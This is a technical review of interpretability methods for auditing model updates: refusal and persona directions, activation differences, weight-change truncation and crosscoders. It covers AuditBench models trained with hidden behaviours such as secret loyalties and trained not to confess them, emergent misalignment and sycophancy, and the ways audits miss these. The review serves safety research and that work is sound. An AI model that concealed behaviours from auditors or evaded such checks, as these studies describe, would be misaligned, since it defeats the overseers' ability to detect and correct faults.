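With both safety objectives, the behaviour changed greatly even though the direction hardly moved. The gap between harmful and harmless requests along the original direction (the length times the cosine) fell only from 2.89 to about 2.74, so an auditor who looked only at this gap would probably have reported little change. The gap also can't show whether the update made the model stricter or more lenient. Training on the tasks alone and training with imitated safety examples turned the direction by similar amounts, but harmful compliance rose to 69.6 percent with the first and fell to 1.0 percent with the second.

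A shift shared by harmful and harmless requests could explain part of this. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal reading exceeds 4, and harmful and harmless requests have average readings of 5 and 2. If an update raises both readings by 3, the direction and the gap between the averages stay the same, but the model now refuses harmless requests too. Auditors should therefore record the readings for each kind of request, not only the difference. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado don't report these readings, so it's unclear whether the readings would have revealed the change in Mistral.

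Recomputing the refusal direction after an update isn't always enough to restore its effect on refusals. In the original Llama 3 8B, removing the direction eliminated 69 percent of refusals. After the model was trained to imitate safety examples, removing the recomputed direction eliminated only 6 percent. The direction still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but the model relied on it much less to refuse.

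Refusal behaviour can change even when a refusal reading stays stable, so auditors need to measure refusal and persona together, before and after the stage where they might interact. In the gate example, the refusal reading before the multiplication is 4 whether or not the model is compliant, and only the later reading falls to 0.4. Late layers need particular attention because *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction drifted strongly there during instruction fine-tuning in all three models it examined. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B also diverge most in late layers, so an early reading can easily confuse the two.

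An audit that uses only direct malicious requests could miss a fine-tuned evil persona. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in a model fine-tuned to be evil, the evil-persona reading stayed near its baseline when direct malicious requests failed, but rose when jailbreaks that fitted the persona succeeded.

Even measuring refusal and persona together at several layers might not be enough if the model combines them along a direction the auditor isn't measuring. The updates in Mistral and Llama were also LoRA adapters trained on about 15,000 task examples, far smaller than a full post-training run. None of these experiments tested whether refusal and persona readings together would predict how a model refuses after a full update, so auditors still have to test refusals directly.

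## Audits that read only the largest directions of a change

To use a refusal or persona direction, an auditor must already know which one to measure. For example, feature #10 can give an early warning in GPT-4o only because Wang and colleagues had already found it. An auditor can instead subtract the old model from the new one and study only the largest directions of the difference.

### Reading the average activation difference

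The simplest of these audits uses the average change in activation. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) tested it on 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong tips for baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six were misaligned after training on bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

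The procedure treats the training data as unknown:

1. Run the old and new models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. For each of the first five tokens, subtract the old middle-layer activation from the new one, and average the differences over the samples. This gives five vectors.
2. Convert each vector into words. One way is to apply the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next token. Another is to insert the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, and to record which word comes out.
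3. Steer the new model with each vector while it answers 20 unrelated requests, at the highest strength that keeps its answers coherent.
4. Give the words and the steered answers to an investigating agent (here GPT-5), which may also send a limited number of prompts to both models. The agent then describes what it thinks the training data was.

In the second step, for example, if the difference is $(3,4)$ and the matrix represents "cake" by $(0.6,0.8)$ and "tax" by $(0.8,-0.6)$, their scores are 5 and 0, so "cake" comes first in the list.

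In the real models, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 words at the most informative of the five positions were relevant to the training data. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When Minder and colleagues steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks. Chopra could have missed such a vector, because he subtracted the average change before computing principal components.

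A grading model scored the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the agent had found the broad purpose of the training.

| Information for the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is a large advantage, but a grade of 2 doesn't mean that the agent found the fault. For the misaligned models, the agent could earn that grade by naming the topic or noticing that the advice was bad. With no prompts allowed, it reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six. An auditor who sees the word "stocks" can infer that an update involved finance, but training on good financial advice would presumably produce the same word. None of the 33 models was a matched control trained on good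 advice, so the study hasn't shown that the signals the method finds are absent from harmless fine-tunes.

### Why narrow training leaves such a clear trace

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes makes all of them easier to predict, and the data contains no other text on which the same push would make predictions worse.

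To test this, they ran both models on the same text and set the new model's reading on the difference back to the old model's reading:

$$\tilde h = h_{\rm new}-(\hat r\cdot h_{\rm new}-\hat r\cdot h_{\rm old})\,\hat r$$

With $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$, an old activation of $(2,1)$ has a reading of 2 and a new one of $(5.8,4.4)$ has a reading of 7. The formula changes the new activation to $(2.8,0.4)$, which returns the reading to 2. Feature #10 lacked this closer test of necessity.

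Restoring the old reading made all three tested models worse at predicting their own training documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the push was overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse at ordinary text, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect on it. These control directions were differences between activations at two random tokens. The model probably uses such differences, so they are a stronger control than the random vectors in many steering experiments.

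If the cause is overfitting, more varied data should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added ordinary web text. As few as 4,000 extra samples weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 extra samples the agents' average grade never rose above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, which may explain part of the weakening.

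The misaligned models are more worrying because mixing unrelated chats into the bad advice weakened the trace but reduced misalignment only slightly. Some trace remained, since the agent still did better with the differences than the 50-prompt agent did without them. But the trace's strength is a poor guide to how harmful an update is, and seems to depend more on how uniform the training data was.

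Full post-training, which uses very varied data, seems to leave almost no trace of this kind. When Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their official chat versions, the activation differences yielded hardly more relevant words than ordinary activations did. The test may have been too strict, since they had to use another chat dataset in place of the real training data, and chat training has no single topic to name. The trace was also faint in three image-reading models adapted to medicine, food and satellite pictures, though an agent that saw the differences and sent no prompts still did better than an agent that sent 50 prompts without seeing the differences.

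A narrow fine-tune remains detectable on top of full post-training. For five sets of false facts in two models, the agent did about as well when the comparison started from the base model and so included all of the chat training. Minder and colleagues take this as a warning that narrow fine-tunes are unrealistic test cases. It also means the method is best at finding a uniform dataset used at the end of training, and much less useful to an auditor checking a developer's own broad update.

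### Keeping only the largest part of each weight change

Unlike an activation difference, a weight difference doesn't depend on the text that the auditor feeds to the models, so it could reveal a behaviour that the auditor's prompts never trigger. The main test of this idea uses a public collection of models with hidden behaviours.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained some models on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which the assistant had shown the behaviour, and others on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated it. They then trained a second LoRA adapter to stop each model from confessing, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by a method that also penalised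 confessions. The finished weight change is the sum of the two adapters. Combining the 14 behaviours, two kinds of data and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 models, which also have smaller Qwen 3 14B versions.

An experiment posted online in May 2026 tried to remove the second adapter's effect without knowing which part of the sum it was. It used a singular value decomposition, which writes each weight change as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

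$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

Each piece responds to one input direction $v_i$, writes along one output direction $u_i$, and has a size given by its singular value $\sigma_i$. The stable rank, which the persona-subspace experiments also used, is here the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.

A change with singular values 5 and 2 has rank 2, but its stable rank is only $29/25=1.16$ because the first singular value is much larger than the second. If both singular values were 5, the stable rank would be 2. In a Qwen adapter from AuditBench, most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2.

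The experimenters guessed that the first and strongest piece of each matrix held the hidden behaviour, and that the weaker pieces held the training not to confess it. They therefore kept only the first piece, asked the resulting model 15 general questions about its quirks, and had GPT-5 propose ten possible behaviours from the answers. An audit succeeded if one of the ten was right.

This worked in 85 to 98 percent of audits of the models trained on documents, but in only 18 to 38 percent of audits of the models trained on transcripts. In one case, the complete model gave a bland answer about hedging too much. After truncation, it answered that it might agree too readily with people who claim certain professional credentials. This was close to its actual behavior, which was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

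The first range is less impressive next to AuditBench's other results. Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each model, also with ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. Its best tool had a second language model write many varied text openings, which the target continued without a chat format. With this tool, the agent succeeded 58 percent of the time overall, and 82.6 and 86.6 percent of the time on the two groups of document-trained models. The tool requires neither the old model nor access to weights.

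The two sets of results also aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5 is a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5. The best control would have been to give GPT-5 the untruncated models' answers to the same 15 questions.

A success rate of 98 percent doesn't establish that the first piece contains the behaviour. Truncation also makes the whole weight change smaller, and the training against confession may have been more fragile. Shrinking the complete change by the same amount, or keeping only the second piece, would help separate these explanations.

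Simple matrices show when truncation can separate two changes. In

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

let the first row write the hidden behaviour and the second row write the silence about it. Truncating the first matrix removes the 2 and leaves the behaviour. The second matrix already has rank 1, because the same input triggers both, so truncation changes nothing. And if the silence in the first matrix had a size of 6 instead of 2, truncation would keep the silence and remove the behaviour.

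The difference between documents and transcripts also has a more ordinary explanation. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models confessed 59 percent of the time and the transcript-trained ones 10.5 percent. A model learns to describe a behaviour from documents that describe it, whereas demonstrations mostly teach it to carry out the behaviour. Even completely undoing the training against confession would therefore produce few confessions from the transcript-trained models. Most post-training uses example answers, preferences and rewards, so the lower range is probably the better guide to an ordinary update.

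The experimenters also tested a model with 52 trained biases. It had learned to exploit supposed preferences of reward models (the models that score answers during training), for instance by writing whole numbers with a decimal place. The stable ranks were much higher than in AuditBench. The audit found none of the biases with one piece per matrix, and three with either two or three pieces. With three pieces, the agent also began to suspect that reward models were involved. The agent could make only ten guesses, so it could have found at most ten biases.

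### Comparing one weight change with another

A weight change can also serve as the yardstick. Another experiment fine-tuned one copy of a model on answers that showed a trait and another copy on answers that showed its opposite. The difference between the two sets of weights is a direction in weight space:

$$w=\theta_+-\theta_-$$

Adding $w$ to a model's weights steers it, much as adding a persona vector to its activations does. When both methods used the same training examples, weight steering changed sycophancy more effectively on questions unlike those examples, especially in what the model said rather than only its tone. In a model trained always to answer school mathematics problems, weight steering restored refusals of harmful questions phrased as mathematics problems, while activation steering did not. Mixing refusals into the training data also generalised surprisingly well.

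One likely reason is that activation steering adds the same vector to every token. A rank-1 weight change adds $(a\cdot h)\,b$, which depends on the activation $h$. With $a=(0,1)$, it adds $3b$ for a request with activation $(2,3)$ and nothing for one with $(2,0)$. If the second entry measures harm, this change affects only harmful requests. The comparison may still be unfair to activation steering, since the experimenters tried only a few of the many ways to steer.

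An auditor would be more interested in the monitoring result, which doesn't require a prompt that makes the model misbehave. With a few exceptions, the cosine between an update's weight change and an "evil" weight direction distinguished fine-tunes on data that causes emergent misalignment from control fine-tunes. One version of the evil direction came from ordinary personality questions and another from the misalignment datasets themselves. The first is more relevant to an auditor, who won't have examples of the fault.

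This is compatible with the persona-subspace experiments, where only 0.3 percent of the weight change wrote directly along the persona directions. Those experiments tested for an activation direction inside a weight change. Comparing two weight changes can show that both work through the same indirect route, even if neither writes along the persona direction.

The cosine would probably be much less useful for a full update. Suppose the evil direction is $(0.6,0.8,0)$. An update of $(3,4,0)$ has a cosine of 1 with it. If the update also teaches harmless skills and becomes $(3,4,12)$, the cosine falls to 0.38, although the harmful part is just as large. The projection onto the evil direction is 5 in both cases, so auditors should record it too. They would still need to know how large the projection usually is after harmless updates of the same size.

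### The largest change may not be the one that matters

Methods that keep only the largest part of an update rely on the assumption that size indicates importance. An experiment posted in August 2026 tested a similar assumption on one fine-tune each of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both of which gave bad medical advice.

The experimenter divided the Qwen model into 1,008 parts (784 attention heads and 224 groups of neurons) and searched for a small set whose outputs, when copied from the original model, would make the fine-tuned model safe again. The search selected 17 attention heads. The amount that fine-tuning had changed a part's weights poorly predicted the part's effect on behaviour (rank correlation −0.17), so an auditor who inspected the most-changed parts first would have started with the wrong parts.

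The table shows how another language model judged the answers to 36 medical questions without knowing which condition each answer came from. It judged the remaining answers in each set of 36 to be borderline.

| Qwen model | Safe answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, average difference removed | 10 | 18 |
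| Fine-tuned, three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 9 |

Removing the average difference between the two models' activations, which is close to what Minder and colleagues read, undid only part of the damage. Adding it to the original model had an even smaller effect. Safe answers fell from 14 of 15 to 9, but only two answers became unsafe, and a random vector of the same length lowered safe answers to 12. So the direction seems partly necessary for the damage, but there is little evidence that it is sufficient.

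A score based on multiple-choice questions would have led to the opposite conclusion. Adding the direction reduced the original model's preference for safe options from 25.1 to −0.2, while adding the random vector reduced it only to 19.9. Log-probabilities were similarly misleading in the persona-subspace experiments, where they rose for malicious answers even after harmless training. An auditor should judge the model's written answers before concluding that a direction controls a behaviour.

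These numbers are rough because they come from 15 to 36 questions and one training run per model. Copying heads in the Llama model raised safe answers from 3 to 19 of 30, compared with 24 for the original, but only after the experimenter adjusted a setting of the search. The search also needs medical questions that expose the fault, so it is suited to locating and repairing a known problem. The results are compatible with a small set of controls, since 17 of 784 heads is few, but they suggest that the average difference can miss much of that set.

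### Fifty-three traits in two models

An auditor can also choose a long list of traits in advance and measure each one. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) did this in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The traits describe clinicians, teachers, agents that carry out tasks, and personality in general.

For each trait, they computed a persona vector as a difference in means and added it at increasing strengths. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100. Zeng and colleagues then sorted the traits with two numbers, the score without steering and the average gain at full strength:

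- A *natural* trait scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points.
- A *steerable* trait scores below 70 and gains at least 10.
- An *intractable* trait scores below 70 and gains at most 10, or the method yields no usable vector.

| Traits | Qwen: natural, steerable, intractable | gpt-oss: natural, steerable, intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| General (19) | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 4 |
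| Teacher (8) | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
| Agent (9) | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |

For gpt-oss, the counts leave out one general trait that yielded no vector at all, although Zeng and colleagues call it intractable too.

The natural traits are mostly ones developers would want, such as empathy in a clinician or patience in a teacher. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable, including all six natural ones. Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole in both models, hallucination in Qwen and sycophancy in gpt-oss. This fits the account in the Assistant Axis, where post-training leaves a model near one edge of a space of characters, with more room to move away from that edge than further toward it.

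The labels aren't necessarily fixed properties of the models. A trait that already scores 90 can gain at most 10 points, so a high starting score almost guarantees the label "natural". The vectors also keep their original lengths, so one trait may seem more steerable than another only because its vector is longer. Zeng and colleagues didn't steer with random vectors of the same length, and gpt-oss judged its own answers.

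They compared two finished models rather than one model before and after an update. To check an update, an auditor would have to repeat the measurements, which would take roughly 10 hours on one GPU for each trait, or about 500 hours for the whole list.

Zeng and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut that uses only the score without steering and a check of whether the model will produce examples of the trait at all. It matched the full procedure's labels for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss. Much of this agreement is built in, because the full procedure uses the same score and the same threshold of 70. The shortcut is also only a behavioural test, so it can't detect a change before it shows in the answers, which is the main reason for reading activations.

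### Why "evil" had no vector

The missing trait in gpt-oss was "evil". The method starts by instructing the model to show the trait, but gpt-oss refused when the instruction contained the word "evil". This left no evil answers to average, so the method had no average to subtract from.

Zeng and colleagues obtained the vector from a published fine-tune of gpt-oss that puts completing a task above honesty and consent. This version did follow the instruction, and its "evil" answers scored 56 on average, compared with 4 for the contrasting ones. The researchers computed the vector from these answers and added it to the original gpt-oss, whose average evil score then reached 62.

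The individual scores had a standard deviation of 44, close to the maximum possible with that average (about 49), so most answers must have been either very evil or not evil at all. Some of the answers that were not evil were refusals that began in the model's written reasoning, after it identified the response as heading towards harmful content. The persona vector could start the behaviour, but a later step could still stop it, much as refusal and persona seem to interact at different stages in Llama.

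An "intractable" label can mean that the model has no such direction, or that it has one but its safety training makes it refuse to produce the examples the auditor needs. The second case is the dangerous one because a later fine-tune might remove the refusals and leave the direction in place.

A fine-tuned relative may not exist, or it may represent the trait differently from the original. The persona-subspace method could avoid these problems because the model only reads one neutral answer under two descriptions of its writer and never has to write anything harmful. The method would be worth trying on gpt-oss, although a model that refuses to play a character might also represent the description differently.

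### Conditional behaviours, mixed updates and unlisted traits

A behaviour that appears only under certain conditions is hard to find with averages. Suppose an update adds $(1,0)$ to every activation and also adds $(0,10)$ on texts that mention a particular country, which make up one in 1,000. The average change is $(1,0.01)$. An auditor who reads only this average will see the harmless first change and miss the second, which is ten times as large.

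Weight changes include conditional behaviours whatever text the auditor uses, but the auditor still has to elicit them. In the rank-1 audits, failures were concentrated among behaviours that depend on context, such as poisoning training data, while deference to users and emotional bonding were easy to find. The 15 questions were about the model itself and didn't recreate the situations in which it would misbehave. Trait lists have the same weakness when the test questions don't include the trigger.

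When an update changes several things at once, its largest direction may be a mixture of them. If one change adds $(3,0)$ to every activation and another adds $(0,4)$, the average is $(3,4)$, which may not correspond to any single word or trait. Keeping more directions helps only if each behaviour has its own, and in the model with 52 biases, keeping a third piece per matrix revealed no further biases. Traits may also interfere with each other when steered together. Zeng and colleagues added the vectors for all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen, and in 40 pairs, all of steerable traits, both traits became much weaker than when steered alone. But adding two vectors at full strength also makes a larger total push, which may have damaged the answers in general.

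Finally, a list of traits covers only what its authors thought of. The 53 traits include sycophancy and hallucination, which resemble some of AuditBench's behaviours, but they omit secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. Activation differences, truncated weights and crosscoders don't need a list, but an auditor still has to recognise the fault in what they return. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often failed at this step. It neglected useful tools, couldn't separate evidence from noise, or saw the evidence but didn't form a hypothesis from it.

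Changing the listed traits can also change unlisted ones. In the August 2026 experiment, disabling 17 parts of a chat model reduced its sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness, as intended. But on two-choice personality questions, its rate of psychopathic answers rose from 9 to 35 percent, and its rate of narcissistic answers from 20 to 36 percent. The experimenter noticed only because the tests happened to include those traits.

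## Audits that compare two models feature by feature

A feature-by-feature comparison doesn't need a list of traits, and it can reveal changes that an average hides, such as one that occurs only on texts about a particular country. If a dictionary has a feature for such a change, an auditor will see the country immediately in the texts where the feature is most active. The model doesn't have to misbehave during the audit, because the auditor can collect activations while the model reads ordinary text.

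All of this depends on having a dictionary that contains the feature.

### One dictionary for two models

A dictionary trained only on the earlier model, like the one Wang and colleagues used, may lack a direction for a feature that further training adds. Suppose it contains only the directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and post-training changes the activation on requests for copyrighted text from $(3,4,0)$ to $(3,4,5)$. The dictionary reconstructs both as $(3,4,0)$, so a comparison of features shows no change.

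The problem may be small on average, because Galichin and colleagues' old dictionaries still fitted the chat models fairly well. But a rare behaviour could lie mostly in the part those dictionaries didn't capture.

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on both models at once. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder computes one score $z_j$ per feature from the two activations together. Each feature has one direction for the old model and one for the new:

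$$\hat h^{\rm old}=\sum_j z_j\,d_j^{\rm old},\qquad \hat h^{\rm new}=\sum_j z_j\,d_j^{\rm new}$$

The lengths of the two directions show which model uses the feature:

$$R_j=\frac{\lVert d_j^{\rm new}\rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\rm old}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\rm new}\rVert}$$

A feature with the direction $(3,4)$ in both models has $R=0.5$ and counts as shared. If its direction is $(0,0)$ in the old model and $(3,4)$ in the new one, $R=1$ and the feature counts as exclusive to the new model.

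A feature that only the new model uses may represent a concept the old model already had. Suppose the old model represents villains only when it reads fiction, and training makes the new model do so on medical questions too. Because the two models share one score per feature, the crosscoder may need a second villain feature for medical questions, which only the new model uses. An auditor would want to see that feature, but it doesn't show that training created the concept. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call the inability to distinguish new concepts from old ones used in new contexts a significant limitation.

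### Reserving features for each model

Ordinary crosscoder training favours shared features because they reduce the reconstruction error for both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's diff tool, therefore divides the dictionary in advance. It reserves 5 percent of the 131,072 features for the first model and 5 percent for the second, and the two models share the rest. A reserved feature's direction in the other model is fixed at zero.

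They first tested this on synthetic activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which existed in only one model. The divided dictionary recovered more of the 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives.

They then compared two pairs of finished chat models, Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and gpt-oss-20b with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models split text into tokens differently ("1989" may be one token or two), so the researchers matched stretches of identical text and used the activation at the last token of each. The training data was 100 million matched pairs, half from web text and half from chats. They tested the features by steering:

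| Feature | Found in | Effect of amplifying | Effect of suppressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen3, DeepSeek | Pro-government propaganda | Franker answers about Tiananmen Square |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Claims of American superiority | No notable effect |
| Copyright refusal | gpt-oss | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe, on copyright grounds | Attempts at song lyrics, mostly invented |
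| ChatGPT identity | gpt-oss | Answers that introduce the model as ChatGPT | Not described |

Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese loans to developing countries. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected political features because of earlier work on censorship, but the copyright feature surprised them.

The steering evidence for the Communist Party feature is good. On 30 questions about China, amplifying the feature made the answers more aligned with the government and suppressing it made them less so, and the answers stayed coherent. Amplifying it when the topic was a controversy in another country also led the model to bring up the Communist Party, so it isn't a general propaganda feature. That the feature reappears in the DeepSeek model is weaker confirmation than it seems, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B.

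Whether these features exist in only one model is less certain. To check, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map between the two models and used it to translate each feature's direction. They steered one model with the original direction and the other with the translation, and a judge model rated how similar the effects were. All the features in the table received the top score for exclusivity, but so did features for hiking trails, severe winter weather and leap years, which both models surely represent. In another top-scoring case, a Llama feature made Llama write about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". That looks more like a failed translation than evidence that Qwen lacks the concept.

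The choice of models is a bigger problem for an auditor of updates, because neither pair consists of a model and its own later version. Anthropic suggests that the tool might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy if someone had compared the update with the previous version. But the paper reports that the method can struggle to compare a base model with its fine-tune. Preliminary experiments ran into "mirror features", presumably near-copies of one concept in both reserved sections. Anthropic says it hasn't yet applied the tool to frontier models, though Jiralerspong and Bricken report that it used another form of model diffing to track evaluation awareness during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

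### The cost of checking the candidates

The comparison of Llama and Qwen produced far more candidates than findings:

| Stage | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved features | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active, with a description that predicts where they activate | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged as important by a language model | 251 | 351 |
| Presented as findings with a clear steering effect | 4 | 1 |

Most of the 602 flagged features concern general safety topics such as sexual content, violence and hacking. Many have close counterparts in the other model's reserved section, and the two models refuse requests on these topics in similar ways, so these features are probably false positives. Some false positives are to be expected because the dictionary reserves 6,553 features for each model, regardless of how many real differences exist.

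The flagging step also reintroduces a kind of list, because the language model judged each feature's description against a set of categories. These included censorship, deception, medical misinformation and a catch-all for other concerning behaviour. The model could easily drop a feature whose description sounded harmless.

Which features appear depends on the size of the reserved sections and on chance. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five such dictionaries, with 1, 3 or 5 percent of the features reserved for each model. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, the loans feature in three, and the Taiwan and Hong Kong features in two each. With 1 percent reserved, one broad feature covered Chinese government control. The three runs with 5 percent reserved also produced narrower political features, but different ones each time. Features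 for Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19 appeared in only one run. A feature's absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that the models don't differ in that respect.

Each comparison took about 24 hours on three H100 GPUs to collect activations, another 24 hours on one GPU to train the dictionary, and roughly 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 to describe and check the features. By contrast, Arditi and colleagues computed refusal directions from 256 instructions.

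### Whether refusal or persona readings would have found the same behaviours

Nobody has measured refusal and persona directions on these pairs, but the behaviours themselves suggest what such readings would show.

Copyright refusal is the most likely to show up. Joad and colleagues found that directions for different kinds of refusal overlap, so a direction computed from several kinds would probably give a high reading when gpt-oss refuses to write out song lyrics. But the auditor would have to think to include such requests, because a standard set of harmful requests contains few of them.

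Persona and refusal directions would only partly reveal censorship in Qwen. Unsteered Qwen refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, which a refusal direction might detect. Asked about democracy in Hong Kong, it doesn't refuse but recites the government's position. Because it does this in the tone of a helpful assistant, its reading on the Assistant Axis would probably look normal, and its reading on a toxic persona direction would probably change little.

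Neither kind of reading would be likely to reveal American exceptionalism, which involves no refusal and no change of character. It is also the least clear case of a behavioural difference, because Llama's ordinary answers about the United States are fairly balanced and suppressing the feature doesn't noticeably change them. Asking the model its name would reveal the ChatGPT identity, but the Assistant Axis wouldn't, because a model that calls itself ChatGPT and one that calls itself Qwen are both playing an AI assistant.

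Persona directions can capture as a single change a shift that a list of features would split into many modest ones. In the same paper, the researchers computed persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Llama, and compared each with all 131,072 features. The highest cosines were 0.35, 0.38 and 0.26. The feature closest to the evil vector, for torture and sadistic behaviour, therefore accounts for only about 12 percent of the vector's squared length. The next closest features concern manipulation, attempts to bypass safety measures, and dramatic monologues.

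A small group of features can still account for much of a persona. Jiralerspong and Bricken rebuilt each persona vector in Qwen from the ten shared features that best matched it in Llama. In their sample answers, steering Qwen with the rebuilt sycophancy vector made it flatter the user much as Llama did, but they don't report how often this happened.

### Why shared features can look new

The original crosscoder has a further fault, which Minder and colleagues found by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at the middle layer. Training has to keep most features inactive, and the original version does this with an L1 penalty, which charges each feature for its score times the combined length of its two directions:

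$$z_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\rm base}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\rm chat}\rVert\big)$$

This penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to the chat model in two ways.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose a concept with a score of 1 contributes 1.5 to the base model's activation and 5 to the chat model's. For a contribution $c$, training sets the direction's length $d$ to minimise the squared error plus the penalty, say $(c-d)^2+4d$. The best length is $c-2$, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction gets a length of 3 and the base direction a length of 0, so the feature counts as chat-only even though the base model has the concept.

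The other way is decoupling, where one concept is split into two features, one for each model. Suppose both models represent a concept equally, with directions of length 1. One shared feature with score $z$ has a penalty of $z(1+1)=2z$. Two separate features have the same total penalty, $z+z=2z$. Since the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature, a concept that both models represent can appear as something the base model lost and the chat model gained.

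BatchTopK fixes this by removing the penalty on direction length. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text, here about 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes short base directions toward zero. Two separate features also take up two of the limited places where one shared feature would take up one.

To test how many chat-only features were real, Minder and colleagues asked how well each one's contribution, rescaled by a factor $\beta$, could explain each model's activations:

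$$\beta_j^{\rm base}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\lVert\beta\,z_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\rm chat}-h^{\rm base}(x_i)\big\rVert^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\rm base}}{\beta_j^{\rm chat}}$$

A feature that only the chat model has should give a ratio near 0, and one equally present in both models should give a ratio near 1. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is $1.5/5=0.3$, which shows that the concept wasn't new. They also computed the ratio separately for the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, which distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage.

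Most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder classed as chat-only failed this test, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. An auditor using the L1 crosscoder would therefore have spent most of their time on changes that post-training had not made.

### How concentrated a full post-training update is

The comparison of base and chat Gemma covers all of Google's post-training, so it is the nearest evidence on how many features a full update needs. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat model's version of a chosen set of features $S$, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers:

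$$h_S=h^{\rm base}+\sum_{j\in S}z_j\,d_j^{\rm chat}$$

They then measured how far the next-token predictions were from the chat model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With no features added, this distance is the full gap between the two models' predictions.

Using all the crosscoder's features closed 59 percent of the gap over whole answers and 78 percent over roughly the first nine tokens. Among the 3,176 features of the BatchTopK crosscoder that looked most specific to the chat model, the more specific half closed 50 percent of the gap over the first tokens, while the other half closed only 6 percent.

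The effect is therefore quite concentrated relative to the size of the dictionary. But 1,588 features (half of 3,176) is far more than the handful that seem to matter in narrow fine-tunes, and they close only half of the gap.

The number of features doesn't determine the number of directions, though. The 1,588 features could push the activation along hundreds of directions, or mostly along a few, much as Joad and colleagues' 11 refusal directions had a similar effect when added. One test would be to replace the features with the leading principal components of the change and count how many it takes to close the same 50 percent. The paper doesn't report such a test.

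The percentages also leave out whatever post-training changed in the later layers, because those layers always come from the chat model in this experiment. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. Even a dictionary trained on both models can therefore miss a large part of what post-training does, and an old dictionary would presumably miss at least as much.

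The update is more clearly concentrated at certain token positions. The gap between the models was more than three times as large over the first tokens of an answer as over the whole answer. About 40 percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone closed as much of the gap as the best 1,588 features did, or slightly more. This is encouraging for audits that read a few directions, because researchers usually measure refusal directions at these markers. However, copying a whole activation transfers every direction in it, so the result doesn't show that a few directions would be enough.

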